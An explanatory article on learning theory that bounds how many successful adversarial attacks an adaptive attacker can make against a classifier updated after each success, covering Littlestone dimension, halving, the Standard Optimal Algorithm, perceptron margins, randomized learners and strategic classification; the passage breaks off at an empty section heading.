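# Learning from successful adversarial attacks: how many can an adaptive attacker make?

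## What happens in each round, and what counts as a successful attack?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or a type of sign for a photograph taken from a car. Engineers usually obtain one by machine learning, which means running an algorithm on examples that are already correctly labelled. The resulting classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make it fail. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Montasser, 2023), mentions noise too faint for a person to notice, which can mislead an image recogniser, and small stickers on traffic signs, which can mislead a self-driving car.

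Most research on adversarial attacks looks for a classifier that withstands altered inputs from the day it is released. A different kind of guarantee is possible when the classifier can change after release. Suppose an attacker who knows the current classifier keeps trying to make it err. After each success, the people who run the classifier learn which altered input caused the error and what its label should have been, and they may then update the classifier. How many times can the attacker succeed in total if the attempts never stop? *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) formalizes this question, and under its assumptions the answer can be a finite number that holds against every attacker.

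### What the attacker may do to an input

For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains the altered versions of x that the attacker may present in its place. In work on images the usual choice is a ball around x,

U(x) = {z : ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ γ},

which contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most γ. Other researchers have used all the rotations and translations of an image. But U need not have a neat formula. The sets people actually care about are closer to "all images that a human eye cannot tell from x", and nobody knows how to write that down exactly. Montasser asks only that U(x) should never be empty.

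A predictor, or classifier, h is robustly correct on an input x with true label y if h(z) = y for every z in U(x). Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, 7 has the label +1, and U(7) = {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. A predictor that outputs +1 up to 8 and −1 from 9 onwards is correct on 7 but not robustly correct, because the attacker can present 9, which the predictor labels −1. If U(x) contains only x, robust correctness is the same as ordinary correctness.

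### What the learner is judged against

If labels can depend on inputs in any way at all, past examples carry no information about future ones, and no learner can have guaranteed performance. Learning theory therefore fixes a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors used as the benchmark for the learner. H might contain every way of separating points in a plane by a straight line, or every setting of the weights in a given neural network architecture. The learner may use a predictor outside H, such as a majority vote among several members of H.

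The running example is a simple class of threshold predictors on n points on a line, numbered from 1 to n. The predictor h_i labels point j positive exactly when j is at most i. With n = 1,024 there are 1,024 such predictors. For example, h_300 labels points 1 to 300 positive and the rest negative, and h_1024 labels every point positive.

The standard measure of how rich a class is is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, it contains a predictor that produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The thresholds shatter any single point other than point 1. For example, h_500 labels point 500 positive and h_499 labels it negative. The thresholds shatter no pair of points. For example, no threshold labels 300 negative and 700 positive, because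 any threshold high enough to include 700 also includes 300. So the VC dimension of the thresholds is 1, and it would still be 1 with a billion points. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals on a line and 3 for straight lines in a plane.

These numbers matter because a learner can reach a low error rate from a limited number of random, unaltered examples exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows with that dimension. By that standard, thresholds are about as easy to learn as a class can be. They are not as easy under attack, where a different measure matters, the Littlestone dimension, which does grow with n for thresholds.

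### The protocol

In Montasser and colleagues' setup, the learner first receives a training sample S of clean labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D over input-label pairs. The learner and the attacker then play rounds t = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

1. The learner deploys a predictor h_t, which it has computed from S and from the altered inputs and labels of all earlier rounds.
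2. A new clean pair (x_t, y_t) arrives from D. The attacker sees it and the learner does not.
3. The attacker, who knows h_t and U, picks an altered input z_t from U(x_t).
4. The learner receives z_t and predicts h_t(z_t).
5. The learner finds out the true label y_t and may change its predictor for the next round.

The attack in round t is successful if h_t(z_t) ≠ y_t. (The introduction of the 2021 paper prints this condition with h(x_t) where it means h(z_t), and the thesis repeats the slip. Read literally, it would make the attacker's choice of z_t irrelevant. The formal definition in both works has z_t.)

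In the threshold example, suppose D produces either point 100 with a positive label or point 900 with a negative one, each with probability one half. The attacker can turn 100 into any point from 1 to 600, and 900 into any point from 601 to 1,024. The learner knows neither range. In round 1 it deploys h_300. The clean input is 100, the attacker presents 450, and h_300 wrongly labels it negative. The learner sees only that 450 should have been positive. In round 2 it deploys h_700. The clean input is 900, the attacker presents 650, and h_700 wrongly labels it positive. In round 3 it deploys h_500, and the clean input is again 900. The attack fails because every point the attacker can present is above 500 and gets the correct negative label. But h_500 is still vulnerable. If the clean input had been 100, the attacker could have succeeded by presenting 550, for example.

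However large the clean training sample S is, it shows only that 100 is positive and 900 is negative. All 800 thresholds from h_100 to h_899 fit those two labels, but only h_600 is robustly correct on both inputs. Even a learner that knew D perfectly could not tell from D alone which threshold is robustly correct, because that depends on U.

The learner never sees the clean input x_t, so even after a successful attack it cannot directly work out how the attacker changed it. This is the biggest difference from the protocol in *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026), where the learner knows U and receives the clean input and its label after each prediction.

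Montasser and colleagues describe the learner's feedback in two slightly different ways. In their introduction, the learner receives feedback after a successful attack, whereas in their formal protocol it receives the true label in every round. The two versions are equivalent for a conservative learner, which changes its predictor only after a mistake, because the extra labels would only confirm predictions that were already correct.

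The attacker also doesn't have to find a harmful alteration whenever one exists. Search methods such as projected gradient descent, which many researchers use in training, sometimes miss one, and a round in which the search fails adds nothing to the count. If U(x_t) contains x_t itself, the attacker may leave the input unchanged. If h_t mislabels it, that counts as a successful attack, so the count includes ordinary errors as well as those caused by alterations.

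### The count, and the assumption behind it

Write 1[A] for the number that equals 1 when the statement A is true and 0 when it is false. The number of successful attacks is then

M = Σ_{t=1}^{∞} 1[h_t(z_t) ≠ y_t].

The value of M depends on the learner, the attacker, the perturbation set U and the clean inputs that arrive. An attack bound is a number that M cannot exceed for any attacker. The learner must achieve this bound without knowing U, so the same learning rule must work for every perturbation set that satisfies the assumption below.

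Some assumption is necessary because in general M can be infinite. If the attacker in the example could instead turn 900 into any point from 590 upwards, while 100 could still become anything up to 600, the two sets would overlap. The attacker could then present 595 in every round, and the point's true label would be positive when the clean input was 100 and negative when it was 900. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it would err in about half of all rounds indefinitely.

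Montasser and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the data is realizable, which means that some predictor in H is robustly correct on all of it. They state the condition through the robust risk of a predictor h,

R_U(h; D) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ sup_{z∈U(x)} 1[h(z) ≠ y] ].

The robust risk of h is the probability that a clean pair drawn from D has at least one allowed alteration that h mislabels. Realizability requires the smallest robust risk in H (strictly, the infimum) to be zero. The threshold h_600 meets this condition in the original version of the example. No predictor, inside or outside H, can meet it in the overlapping version, because it would have to give 595 both labels.

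This is a strong assumption. It fails if D sometimes mislabels an input, or if the attacker can make an input with one label look exactly like an input with the other. The perturbations it allows the attacker also depend on H, because one hypothesis class may contain a classifier that is robust to a given perturbation set while a less expressive one does not. The agnostic setting drops the assumption, but the 2021 paper leaves extending its attack bounds to that setting as an open problem.

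### Why count attacks and not measure an error rate?

The usual measure of a classifier's robustness is an error rate, which is how often an attack succeeds against a fixed predictor over many random inputs. This rate depends on the attack as well as the predictor. Suppose the learner in the example deploys h_300 and never changes it. An attacker who shifts inputs by at most 50 places can move 100 no further than 150 and 900 no lower than 850. Since h_300 gets all of these right, its measured error rate is zero. A second attacker, who uses the full range and presents 450 whenever the clean input is 100, succeeds half the time against the same predictor. Montasser and colleagues give this as their reason for moving to a model in which the learner can keep adapting. After training ends, the attacker may adjust to the released predictor, or a quite different attacker may appear, and the error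 rate may then be much higher.

The robust risk takes the worst z in each U(x), so it does not depend on any particular attacker. But measuring it requires knowing U and finding that worst z, and Montasser and colleagues note that this search is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. The robust risk also describes a single fixed predictor, while the learner here keeps changing its predictor.

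Bounding M demands more than keeping the error rate low. If a learner suffers at most 10 successful attacks in total, then attacks succeed in at most 1% of the first 1,000 rounds and at most 0.001% of the first million. But an error rate that stays at 0.001% forever still adds up to infinitely many successes. A bound on M does not limit when the successes occur. The tenth may come in round 10 or in round 10 million, so an operator who has counted nine cannot conclude that the current predictor is safe. The count also treats all successes as equal, so it suits a spam filter, where one more failure does little harm, better than a system in which a single failure is a catastrophe.

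### When the learner can get this feedback

The protocol requires someone to recognise afterwards that the classifier was wrong and supply the right label, and it requires operators to be able to replace the classifier while it is in use. Montasser and colleagues claim only that this "might sometimes be possible and appropriate". They have in mind attacks that can be detected in hindsight, and predictors that run in the cloud or on devices that accept remote updates.

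Email filtering fits the protocol fairly well. A spammer rewrites a message until it gets past the filter, and the recipient opens it, recognises it as spam and reports it. The provider now has the altered message and its true label. It doesn't have the spammer's original draft or a list of the spammer's tricks, but the protocol requires neither. The provider can also correct the filter quickly because it runs on the provider's own servers. A camera with no network connection fits badly because its operators cannot update it. Fraud detection also fits badly when victims never notice the fraud, because nobody supplies the label. Even for email, the protocol is idealised, because it assumes that the correct label always arrives before the next message.

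Montasser presents this model as one of several possible ways for a learner to gain access to an attacker's methods. He compares the search for the right one to early research on privacy in data analysis, which also struggled to settle on the right attack models and definitions. The model is useful even where no such feedback exists, because a developer can run an attack program against a classifier before release. Since the developer chose the clean inputs, they have both the altered input and its true label after every successful attack.

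## How does learning from each successful attack limit the total?

After a successful attack, the learner can discard every predictor in H that mislabels the altered input, because none of them can be robustly correct on the data. If the data is realizable, some predictor h* in H is robustly correct, so it gives every altered input its true label and is never discarded. The learner can therefore limit the number of successful attacks by choosing its predictions so that each error rules out a large part of H.

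The version space is the set of predictors in H that agree with every labelled example so far. It starts as the whole of H and can only shrink, and it always contains h*.

### Predicting by majority vote

Suppose H is finite. The halving algorithm labels each input by a majority vote of the version space. If the attacker presents z and the vote gives the wrong label, then at least half of the version space voted for that label, and the learner discards those predictors. After k successful attacks at most |H|/2^k predictors remain. Since h* is always among them, |H|/2^k is at least 1, and so

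k ≤ log₂ |H|.

For the 1,024 thresholds, the cap is log₂ 1,024 = 10. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) works through halving on thresholds, where it becomes binary search. The remaining thresholds always form an unbroken run from some h_a to some h_b, and their majority vote is the threshold in the middle of the run, so the learner can store just a and b instead of counting votes.

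In the earlier example only h_600 is robustly correct, so the true label is positive up to point 600 and negative above it. Suppose the learner starts with all 1,024 thresholds. A patient attacker waits for a clean input that allows a successful attack, then presents the point that rules out the fewest thresholds, which is always right at the edge of the deployed threshold.

| Successful attack | Thresholds still possible | Deployed predictor | Point presented | True label |
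|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1 to h_1024 (1,024) | h_512 | 513 | positive |
| 2 | h_513 to h_1024 (512) | h_768 | 768 | negative |
| 3 | h_513 to h_767 (255) | h_640 | 640 | negative |
| 4 | h_513 to h_639 (127) | h_576 | 577 | positive |
| 5 | h_577 to h_639 (63) | h_608 | 608 | negative |
| 6 | h_577 to h_607 (31) | h_592 | 593 | positive |

After the sixth success, 15 thresholds remain, from h_593 to h_607. Once the learner deploys the middle one, h_600, every further attack fails. The learner has no guarantee of this, because it hasn't ruled out the other 14 thresholds.

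So the attacker succeeded six times out of a possible ten, but with a different perturbation set it can reach all ten. Suppose D always produces the input 100 with a positive label, and the attacker can turn it into any of the 1,024 points. Then only h_1024 is robustly correct, and the attacker succeeds ten times by presenting 513, 769, 897, 961, 993, 1,009, 1,017, 1,021, 1,023 and 1,024 in turn.

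The logarithm keeps the cap small for thresholds, but the cap can still be large for other classes. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights can be set in at most 2^32,000,000 ways, so halving guarantees at most 32 million successful attacks, a bound too large to be of practical use. Computing the vote would also be infeasible, because the running time of halving in its general form grows with the size of H.

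### Learning only from mistakes

The literature has two versions of halving. In the version that Bun and colleagues use, the learner is conservative, meaning that it updates only after a mistake. In the version in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on learning under attack, the learner also discards predictors after rounds that it got right. Both versions have the same cap on mistakes.

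The mistake bound of a learner B, written M(B, H), is the largest number of errors that B can make on any sequence of inputs whose labels all come from a single predictor in H:

M(B, H) = sup_{x_1, x_2, …} sup_{h∈H} Σ_{t=1}^{∞} 1[B's prediction on x_t ≠ h(x_t)],

where B has seen the correct labels of x_1 to x_{t−1} before it predicts the label of x_t. Any learner B with a finite mistake bound has a conservative version with the same bound. The conservative version shows B only the rounds in which the deployed predictor erred and leaves B untouched in all other rounds. The rounds that B sees are themselves a sequence whose labels come from a single predictor in H, and B errs on every one of them. Since B can't err more than M(B, H) times on such a sequence, there can be at most M(B, H) of these rounds.

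This means that an operator who hears only about successful attacks has the same worst-case limit on their number as one who learns every label. The operator also has to replace the deployed predictor at most M(B, H) times, however many inputs arrive. In a particular run, the extra labels may still help. For example, if a user confirms that 590 is positive, the learner can discard every threshold below h_590 without suffering an attack.

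### The Littlestone dimension

The size of H is a crude guide to how many errors an attacker can cause. Suppose there are 1,024 points and 1,024 predictors, called singletons, each of which labels exactly one point positive. Halving gives the same cap of 10 as for thresholds, but the true maximum is 1. The majority vote labels every point negative, so the first error reveals the positive point and identifies the correct predictor. The maximum is still 1 for singletons on the real line, even though log₂ |H| is infinite.

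To force an error whatever the learner predicts, an attacker needs an input that could still have either label. To force a second error, the attacker needs another such input whichever label the first turns out to have, and so on. A large number of predictors is therefore not enough to force many errors. Littlestone (1988) studied learning by counting mistakes in this way in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, and the trees that describe the attacker's options are now called Littlestone trees.

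A Littlestone tree for H is a complete binary tree with an input at each internal node. The two edges below each internal node are labeled +1 and −1. For every path from the root to a leaf, H must contain a predictor that gives each input on the path the label of the edge the path takes from it. The Littlestone dimension lit(H) is the depth of the deepest such tree, and it is infinite if there are trees of every depth.

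The four thresholds h_1 to h_4 have a tree of depth 2 with the point 3 at its root. If 3 is positive, the next point is 4, which separates h_3 from h_4. If 3 is negative, the next point is 2, which separates h_1 from h_2. Every combination of two labels leads to a different threshold. For the 1,024 thresholds, the root is 513 and the next level has 257 and 769. The tree has 10 levels in all, and each path ends at a single threshold. More generally, Montasser and colleagues give the Littlestone dimension of n thresholds as log₂ n.

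Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, treat such a tree as an adversary's plan. Starting at the root, the adversary presents the input at each node, declares that the true label is the opposite of the learner's prediction, and moves down the edge with that label. The learner therefore errs at every node on the path, and the definition of the tree guarantees that some predictor in H agrees with all the declared labels. So no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than lit(H) mistakes against an adversary who may choose inputs and labels freely. An attacker has less freedom, since clean inputs arrive at random and each altered input must lie in U(x). Whether that lets a learner guarantee fewer successful attacks is a separate question.

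The Littlestone dimension always lies between two quantities that are easier to compute:

VC dimension of H ≤ lit(H) ≤ log₂ |H|.

The upper limit holds because any two paths split at some node and give its input opposite labels, so no predictor can fit both. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, so it needs at least 2^d predictors. The lower limit holds because any d inputs that H can label in every possible way form a tree of depth d, with the first input at the root, the second at every node of the next level, and so on. The three numbers are 1, 10 and 10 for the thresholds, and 1, 1 and 10 for the singletons.

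### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Halving is designed to leave few predictors after an error, while Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) is designed to leave a version space of low Littlestone dimension. For an input z, let V⁺ be the predictors in the version space V that label z positive, and V⁻ those that label it negative. The SOA predicts the label whose set has the larger Littlestone dimension, lit(V⁺) or lit(V⁻). If one set is empty, it predicts the label of the other. This rule fixes a label for every possible input, so the learner can deploy it as a predictor before the attacker chooses z.

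Each error the SOA makes lowers the Littlestone dimension of the version space by at least 1. Let d be the dimension of V before an error on z. If V⁺ and V⁻ both had dimension d, each would have a Littlestone tree of depth d. A tree with z at its root, the tree for V⁺ below the +1 edge and the tree for V⁻ below the −1 edge would then be a Littlestone tree for V of depth d + 1, but V has no tree that deep. So the side with the smaller dimension has dimension at most d − 1 (and if the two are equal, both do). The SOA predicts the label of the side with the larger dimension, so after an error the other side becomes the new version space. The dimension starts at lit(H) and can't fall below zero while h* is in the version space, so the SOA makes at most lit(H) errors.

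Together with the adversary's plan above, this shows that lit(H) is exactly the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can have. The name "Littlestone dimension" came much later than the result, apparently in 2009, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

The SOA and halving can disagree. Suppose the version space contains eight thresholds, which all label z positive, and 100 singletons, which all label z negative. The thresholds differ from one another only on one group of inputs, and the singletons only on another. Halving labels z negative because the singletons outnumber the thresholds. If z is positive, the learner has made one error and can make three more while telling the thresholds apart. The SOA labels z positive because the thresholds have dimension 3 and the singletons only 1. If that is right, the thresholds remain and can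 cause three errors. If it is wrong, the learner has made one error and the singletons can cause just one more. The attacker can therefore cause up to four errors against halving and up to three against the SOA.

The SOA's guarantee on the number of errors is optimal, but the algorithm is rarely practical to run because it requires the Littlestone dimension of many subsets of H, which can take a very long time to compute.

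### From mistakes to successful attacks

Everything so far concerns ordinary online learning, where nobody alters anything. Montasser and colleagues transfer it to attacks in their Theorem 8. For any hypothesis class H, any online learner B, any perturbation set U, any attacker and any distribution D that makes the data realizable,

number of successful attacks on B ≤ M(B, H).

If the learner uses the SOA, the number of successful attacks is at most lit(H).

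They prove the theorem in one sentence, noting that it follows directly from the definitions. Written out, the proof has three steps. Let h* be robustly correct on the data.

1. In round t the clean pair is (x_t, y_t), and robust correctness means that h*(z) = y_t for every z in U(x_t).
2. The attacker must choose z_t from U(x_t), so h*(z_t) = y_t.
3. The learner therefore sees a sequence (z_1, y_1), (z_2, y_2), … in which every label agrees with h*. This is exactly the kind of sequence that the mistake bound covers, and each successful attack is one mistake.

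The argument uses the perturbation set U only in its first two steps. The learner can treat an attack like any other hard example, so it doesn't need the clean input behind z_t, the set U, or the attacker's search method. For the 1,024 thresholds, the cap is 10 successful attacks for every perturbation set that leaves at least one threshold robustly correct.

The proof needs realizability to supply h*. Strictly, the assumption is only that the robust risk in H comes arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no single perfect predictor. The bound still holds. For any number of rounds T and any small ε, H contains a predictor with robust risk below ε/T, and with probability at least 1 − ε this predictor is robustly correct on the first T clean pairs. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there is almost surely a predictor in H that labels the first T altered inputs correctly. The first T rounds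 therefore contain at most M(B, H) successes, and because this holds for every T, the total is also at most M(B, H).

This is also the only place where the proof uses the random arrival of clean inputs. If h* is robustly correct on every clean pair that could arise, the attacker could also choose the clean inputs, and the perturbation set could change from round to round, without changing the cap. Montasser remarks that this model "can indeed handle arbitrary new attacks". That is true of attacks that h* withstands, but the guarantee no longer holds if a new attack fools every predictor in H.

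The second step fails if the attacker presents an input outside U(x_t) that h* gets wrong. The third fails if a success goes unreported, because the learner doesn't change and the attacker can present the same input again. A wrong label is worse, because it can make the learner discard h* for good.

The proof does not use the clean training sample S, and a learner can ignore it, though using it can help a little. In the example with h_600, the sample leaves 800 thresholds. Since log₂ 800 is about 9.6, the cap falls from 10 to 9, and no amount of further clean data lowers it again. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) requires U(x) to contain x, but the setting here does not. If x is not in U(x), h* may be right on every altered version of x and wrong on x. A learner that used the clean label to rule out hypotheses would then discard h*, so it should use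 S only when the attacker is allowed to leave inputs unchanged.

Because the theorem holds for any online learner, every known mistake bound also limits the number of successful attacks. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, for example, learns rules over n yes-or-no features, such as whether each of n words occurs in an email. Each rule gives every feature a positive whole-number weight and chooses the label by whether the total weight of the features present reaches a threshold. If the weights and the threshold add up to at most W, Winnow makes at most a constant times W² log n mistakes. Going from a thousand words to a million only doubles this bound. The same bound applies to successful attacks, provided that some rule within the limit W correctly labels every version of a message that the spammer can write.

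### When the dimension is infinite

Now suppose the threshold a can be any real number between 0 and 1, and h_a labels x positive when x is at most a. The VC dimension is still 1, but there is a Littlestone tree of every depth. The root is 1/2, the next level has 1/4 and 3/4, the level after that has 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on. Each label halves the interval in which a can lie, so after d labels the interval has width 1/2^d and still contains infinitely many thresholds. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, and Theorem 8 gives no finite cap.

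Suppose h_0.6 is the only robustly correct threshold and the learner always deploys the midpoint of the remaining interval. If it deploys 0.59, the attacker can present 0.595. If it later deploys 0.601, the attacker can present 0.6005. The deployed threshold approaches 0.6, but unless it equals 0.6 exactly, the attacker can always present a point between the two.

Thresholds have no finite cap partly because the inputs are exact real numbers. A computer that stores each input in 32 bits can distinguish only about 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a cap of 32 successful attacks for thresholds. A gap between the two labels also makes a cap possible. Suppose every point that the attacker can reach from a positive input lies at least 0.001 below every point reachable from a negative one. Then one of the 1,001 thresholds 0, 0.001, 0.002, …, 1 is robustly correct. The learner can use these thresholds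 as its hypothesis class and suffer at most 9 successful attacks, but only if it knows the width of the gap.

### Linear classifiers with a margin

With linear classifiers, a learner can benefit from a gap of this kind without knowing its width. A linear classifier has a vector of weights w and labels an input x by the sign of w·x, so its boundary in the plane is a straight line through the origin. Without a gap between the labels, the Littlestone dimension of these classifiers is infinite when inputs have two or more dimensions.

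The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a simple conservative learner for this class. It starts with w = 0. When it misclassifies an input z with true label y, it replaces w with w + yz. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged. Suppose every input has length at most L, and some vector w* of length 1 satisfies y(w*·z) ≥ γ for every input z and its label y. Every input is then at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the boundary that w* defines. Under these conditions the perceptron makes at most (L/γ)² mistakes, a classical result presented in the course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024).

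The proof compares two quantities. Each mistake adds y(w*·z), which is at least γ, to w*·w. After k mistakes w*·w is therefore at least kγ, and since w* has length 1, so is the length of w. On the other hand, a mistake on z means that y(w·z) ≤ 0, so

‖w + yz‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·z) + ‖z‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + L².

After k mistakes the length of w is at most L√k. So kγ ≤ L√k, which gives k ≤ (L/γ)².

A cap on successful attacks follows from this classical bound by a short derivation. Suppose the clean inputs have length at most R and w* separates them with margin g. The attacker can move each input by a distance of at most r, where r is smaller than g. An altered input z then has length at most R + r. Moving an input by r brings it closer to the boundary by at most r, so w* still separates the altered inputs with margin at least g − r. The sequence that the learner sees meets the conditions of the classical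 result with L = R + r and γ = g − r, and so

number of successful attacks ≤ ((R + r)/(g − r))².

With R = 1 and g = 0.2, the cap is (1/0.2)² = 25 if the attacker cannot alter inputs. If r = 0.1, it is (1.1/0.1)² = 121. Most of the increase comes from the smaller denominator, and the cap rises steeply as r approaches g, reaching 529 at r = 0.15 and 14,161 at r = 0.19. Once r reaches g, the attacker may be able to push inputs onto or across the boundary of w*, and the argument no longer gives a cap.

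The upper limit of 121 is somewhat pessimistic because the formula uses both the greatest length and the smallest margin, which the attacker can't achieve with the same alteration. To lengthen an input by the full 0.1, the attacker must move it directly away from the origin, which also moves it further from the boundary of w*.

The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so the cap is the same for ten features as for ten million if R, g and r are the same. The perceptron doesn't use R, g or r when it runs, so an operator who doesn't know how far the attacker can move an input is still protected, but can't calculate the cap.

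## What changes when the attacker adapts to the deployed predictor?

An adaptive attacker sees the deployed predictor and the outcome of every earlier round, so it can choose each alteration to exploit the learner's current weaknesses. It often succeeds more times than an attacker who chooses every alteration in advance. But the same upper bound on successful attacks applies to both, provided some h* in H labels every altered input correctly.

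### Why adaptation does not raise the cap

The mistake bound M(B, H) still applies to an adaptive attacker, because it covers any sequence of inputs that h* labels correctly, and the attacker's choices produce one such sequence.

An attacker who knows a deterministic learner's rule doesn't need to watch the learner. The rule computes h_t from the earlier inputs and labels, so the attacker can run its own copy and work out every future predictor. In the earlier example where only h_1024 is robustly correct, the attacker could choose all ten points that beat halving before round 1. When clean inputs arrive at random, the attacker can't know in advance which alterations it will be able to make, but it can plan a response to every possible sequence of inputs.

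Adaptation helps an attacker who doesn't know the learning rule. If such an attacker starts with the point 1,024, they succeed once and never again, because only h_1024 labels that point positive. If they instead check the deployed threshold each time and present the next point above it, they succeed ten times. Watching the learner can therefore raise this attacker to the worst-case number of successes, but not above it.

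The cap applies to all attackers combined. If the cap is ten and one spammer has already beaten the filter six times, everyone else together can beat it at most four times. Montasser and colleagues note that developers often want robustness to several perturbation sets at once, and for the purposes of the cap these can be treated as one larger set that contains them all.

But a single h* has to withstand every attacker in the collection. Suppose attacker A can turn 100 into anything up to 600, and 900 into anything from 701 upwards, so the thresholds h_600 to h_700 withstand A. Attacker B can turn 100 into anything up to 500, and 900 into anything from 551 upwards, so h_500 to h_550 withstand B. Either attacker alone can succeed at most ten times, but together they can succeed indefinitely, because the points from 551 to 600 are positive when they come from A and negative when they come from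 B.

### Randomised predictors

A learner might hope to do better by making its predictions partly at random. Whether this works depends on what the attacker sees.

Suppose the learner draws a predictor at random in each round and the attacker sees which one. An adversary who chooses inputs and labels freely can still follow a path down a Littlestone tree and contradict the drawn predictor at every node. The learner errs lit(H) times whichever predictors it draws, so randomness does not help in the worst case. The protocol of Montasser and colleagues fits this setting because their attacker knows h_t. Software on a phone also fits if the attacker can inspect the copy the phone is running.

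The position is different if the predictor runs on a server that tosses its coins after the input has arrived. The attacker may then know the probability of each label but not the outcome. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, found the exact limit for this case. They use binary trees like Littlestone's, with a predictor in H that fits every path, but the paths may have different lengths. Start at the root of such a tree T and choose each edge by a fair coin toss until you reach a leaf. Let E_T be the expected number of edges on this random path. The randomized Littlestone dimension is

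RL(H) = ½ sup_T E_T,

where the supremum is over all such trees. It equals the smallest expected number of errors that a randomised learner can guarantee on realizable sequences.

The factor of one half arises because the adversary presents the input at each node and picks the true label by a fair coin toss. The learner then errs with probability one half, whatever probabilities it has chosen, so its expected number of errors is half the expected length of the path.

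For the 1,024 thresholds, every path of the full tree has length 10, and no tree with at most 1,024 leaves has a longer random path on average. So RL(H) is 5, half the deterministic cap, and randomising can never reduce the cap by more than half. The reduction is much smaller for four singletons on four points. The best tree tests the points one at a time and stops at the first positive answer, so its paths have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3. The expected length is 7/4, so RL(H) is 7/8, compared with a deterministic cap of 1.

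The learner that achieves RL(H) is a variant of the SOA. Let p be the learner's probability of predicting a positive label on an input z. If the true label is negative, the learner makes p mistakes in expectation on z and at most RL(V⁻) later. If it is positive, the learner makes 1 − p in expectation on z and at most RL(V⁺) later. The learner chooses p to minimize the larger total. With four singletons, a positive label identifies the correct one, so RL(V⁺) = 0, while a negative label leaves three singletons, for which RL is 3/4. Setting 1 − p equal to p + 3/4 gives p = 1/8, so both totals are 7/8.

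This guarantee has two weaknesses that the deterministic cap lacks. First, it holds only on average. If the attacker always presents the middle point of the remaining thresholds, the learner makes ten predictions by fair coin toss and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all wrong. Second, the learner has to update after correct predictions as well as errors. If it updated only after errors, the attacker could present the same middle point until the learner got it wrong. Each halving of the version space would then take one error instead of an average of half an error, and the total would again be ten.

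### Attacks held in reserve

A worst-case adversary can force errors quickly. It can make a deterministic learner err in each of the first lit(H) rounds. For randomised learners, Filmus and colleagues show that if the best achievable bound on expected errors is M*, an adversary can force at least M* − √(8M* ln M*) − 1 expected errors within any horizon longer than 2M* rounds. For M* = 1,000, that is at least 763 expected errors within 2,001 rounds.

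The attacker doesn't need to act quickly either. In the timeline below, the cap is 10, the learner runs halving on the 1,024 thresholds, and the attacker can change the clean input 100 to any point.

| Rounds | The attacker presents | Successes so far | Deployed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 513, 769, 897, 961 | 4 | h_992 |
| 5 to 1,000,000 | 100, unaltered | 4 | h_992 |
| 1,000,001 to 1,000,005 | 993, 1,009, 1,017, 1,021, 1,023 | 9 | h_1023 |
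| 1,000,006 to 50,000,000 | 100, unaltered | 9 | h_1023 |
| 50,000,001 | 1,024 | 10 | h_1024 |

During the first quiet period the operator sees 999,996 correct predictions in a row, but the attacker could have succeeded in any of those rounds by presenting 993. The robust risk of h_992 is 1 throughout. The run would justify confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million if the inputs were independent random draws, but the attacker chooses them. A good record is evidence about future performance only if the attacker's method stays the same. A learner that updates after correct predictions would do no better, because the positive label of 100 rules out nothing that the first success had not already ruled out.

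The count of successful attacks proves the current predictor safe only when the count reaches the cap of ten. After the tenth success, only one threshold is left, and no allowed alteration can fool it. An operator may never see ten successes. In the earlier run that ended at h_600, the attacks stopped after six, and the operator could not distinguish this from an attacker who was waiting.

It can also make sense for the attacker to wait. Each success teaches the learner something and leaves fewer successes available, so a fraudster might save the last few for the most valuable transactions. But a rival attacker may present 1,024 in the meantime, which would close every remaining gap at once.

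### When people respond to the classifier

So far h* has been right about every altered version of an input, so the attacker's choice of version didn't matter. In strategic classification, the best predictor in H has a weaker property, and the argument no longer holds.

Strategic classification concerns people who change their features to get a favourable decision. For example, loan applicants open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores, and students retake tests before they apply to a university. These changes do not affect whether the applicant will repay or the student will do well, and deserving people make them as well as undeserving ones.

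Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, studied the online version with a manipulation graph. Each node is a possible profile of features, and an edge from x to x′ means that a person with profile x can present x′. Let N[x] be the set containing x and every profile reachable from it by one edge. It plays the part of U(x). In each round the learner announces a classifier h_t, and a person with true profile x_t and true label y_t arrives. If h_t rejects x_t but approves some profile in N[x_t], the person switches to a profile that it approves. Otherwise they present x_t. The learner sees the presented profile z_t and the label y_t, but never sees x_t unless it can work it out. (For loans this feedback is generous, since a lender rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

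The data is realizable in this setting if some h* in H would make no errors when people respond to h* itself. That means

y = +1 exactly when h*(z) = +1 for at least one z in N[x].

This is the same as robust correctness for undeserving people, because h* must reject every profile they can reach, but it is weaker for deserving people. Robust correctness would require h* to approve every profile a deserving person might present, whereas here it only has to approve one, because the person will find and present that profile if h* is deployed. But the learner sees responses to h_t, and a deserving person responding to h_t may present a profile that h* rejects. There may therefore be no predictor in H that agrees with the sequence of presented profiles and labels, so Theorem 8 no longer applies.

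### A small graph

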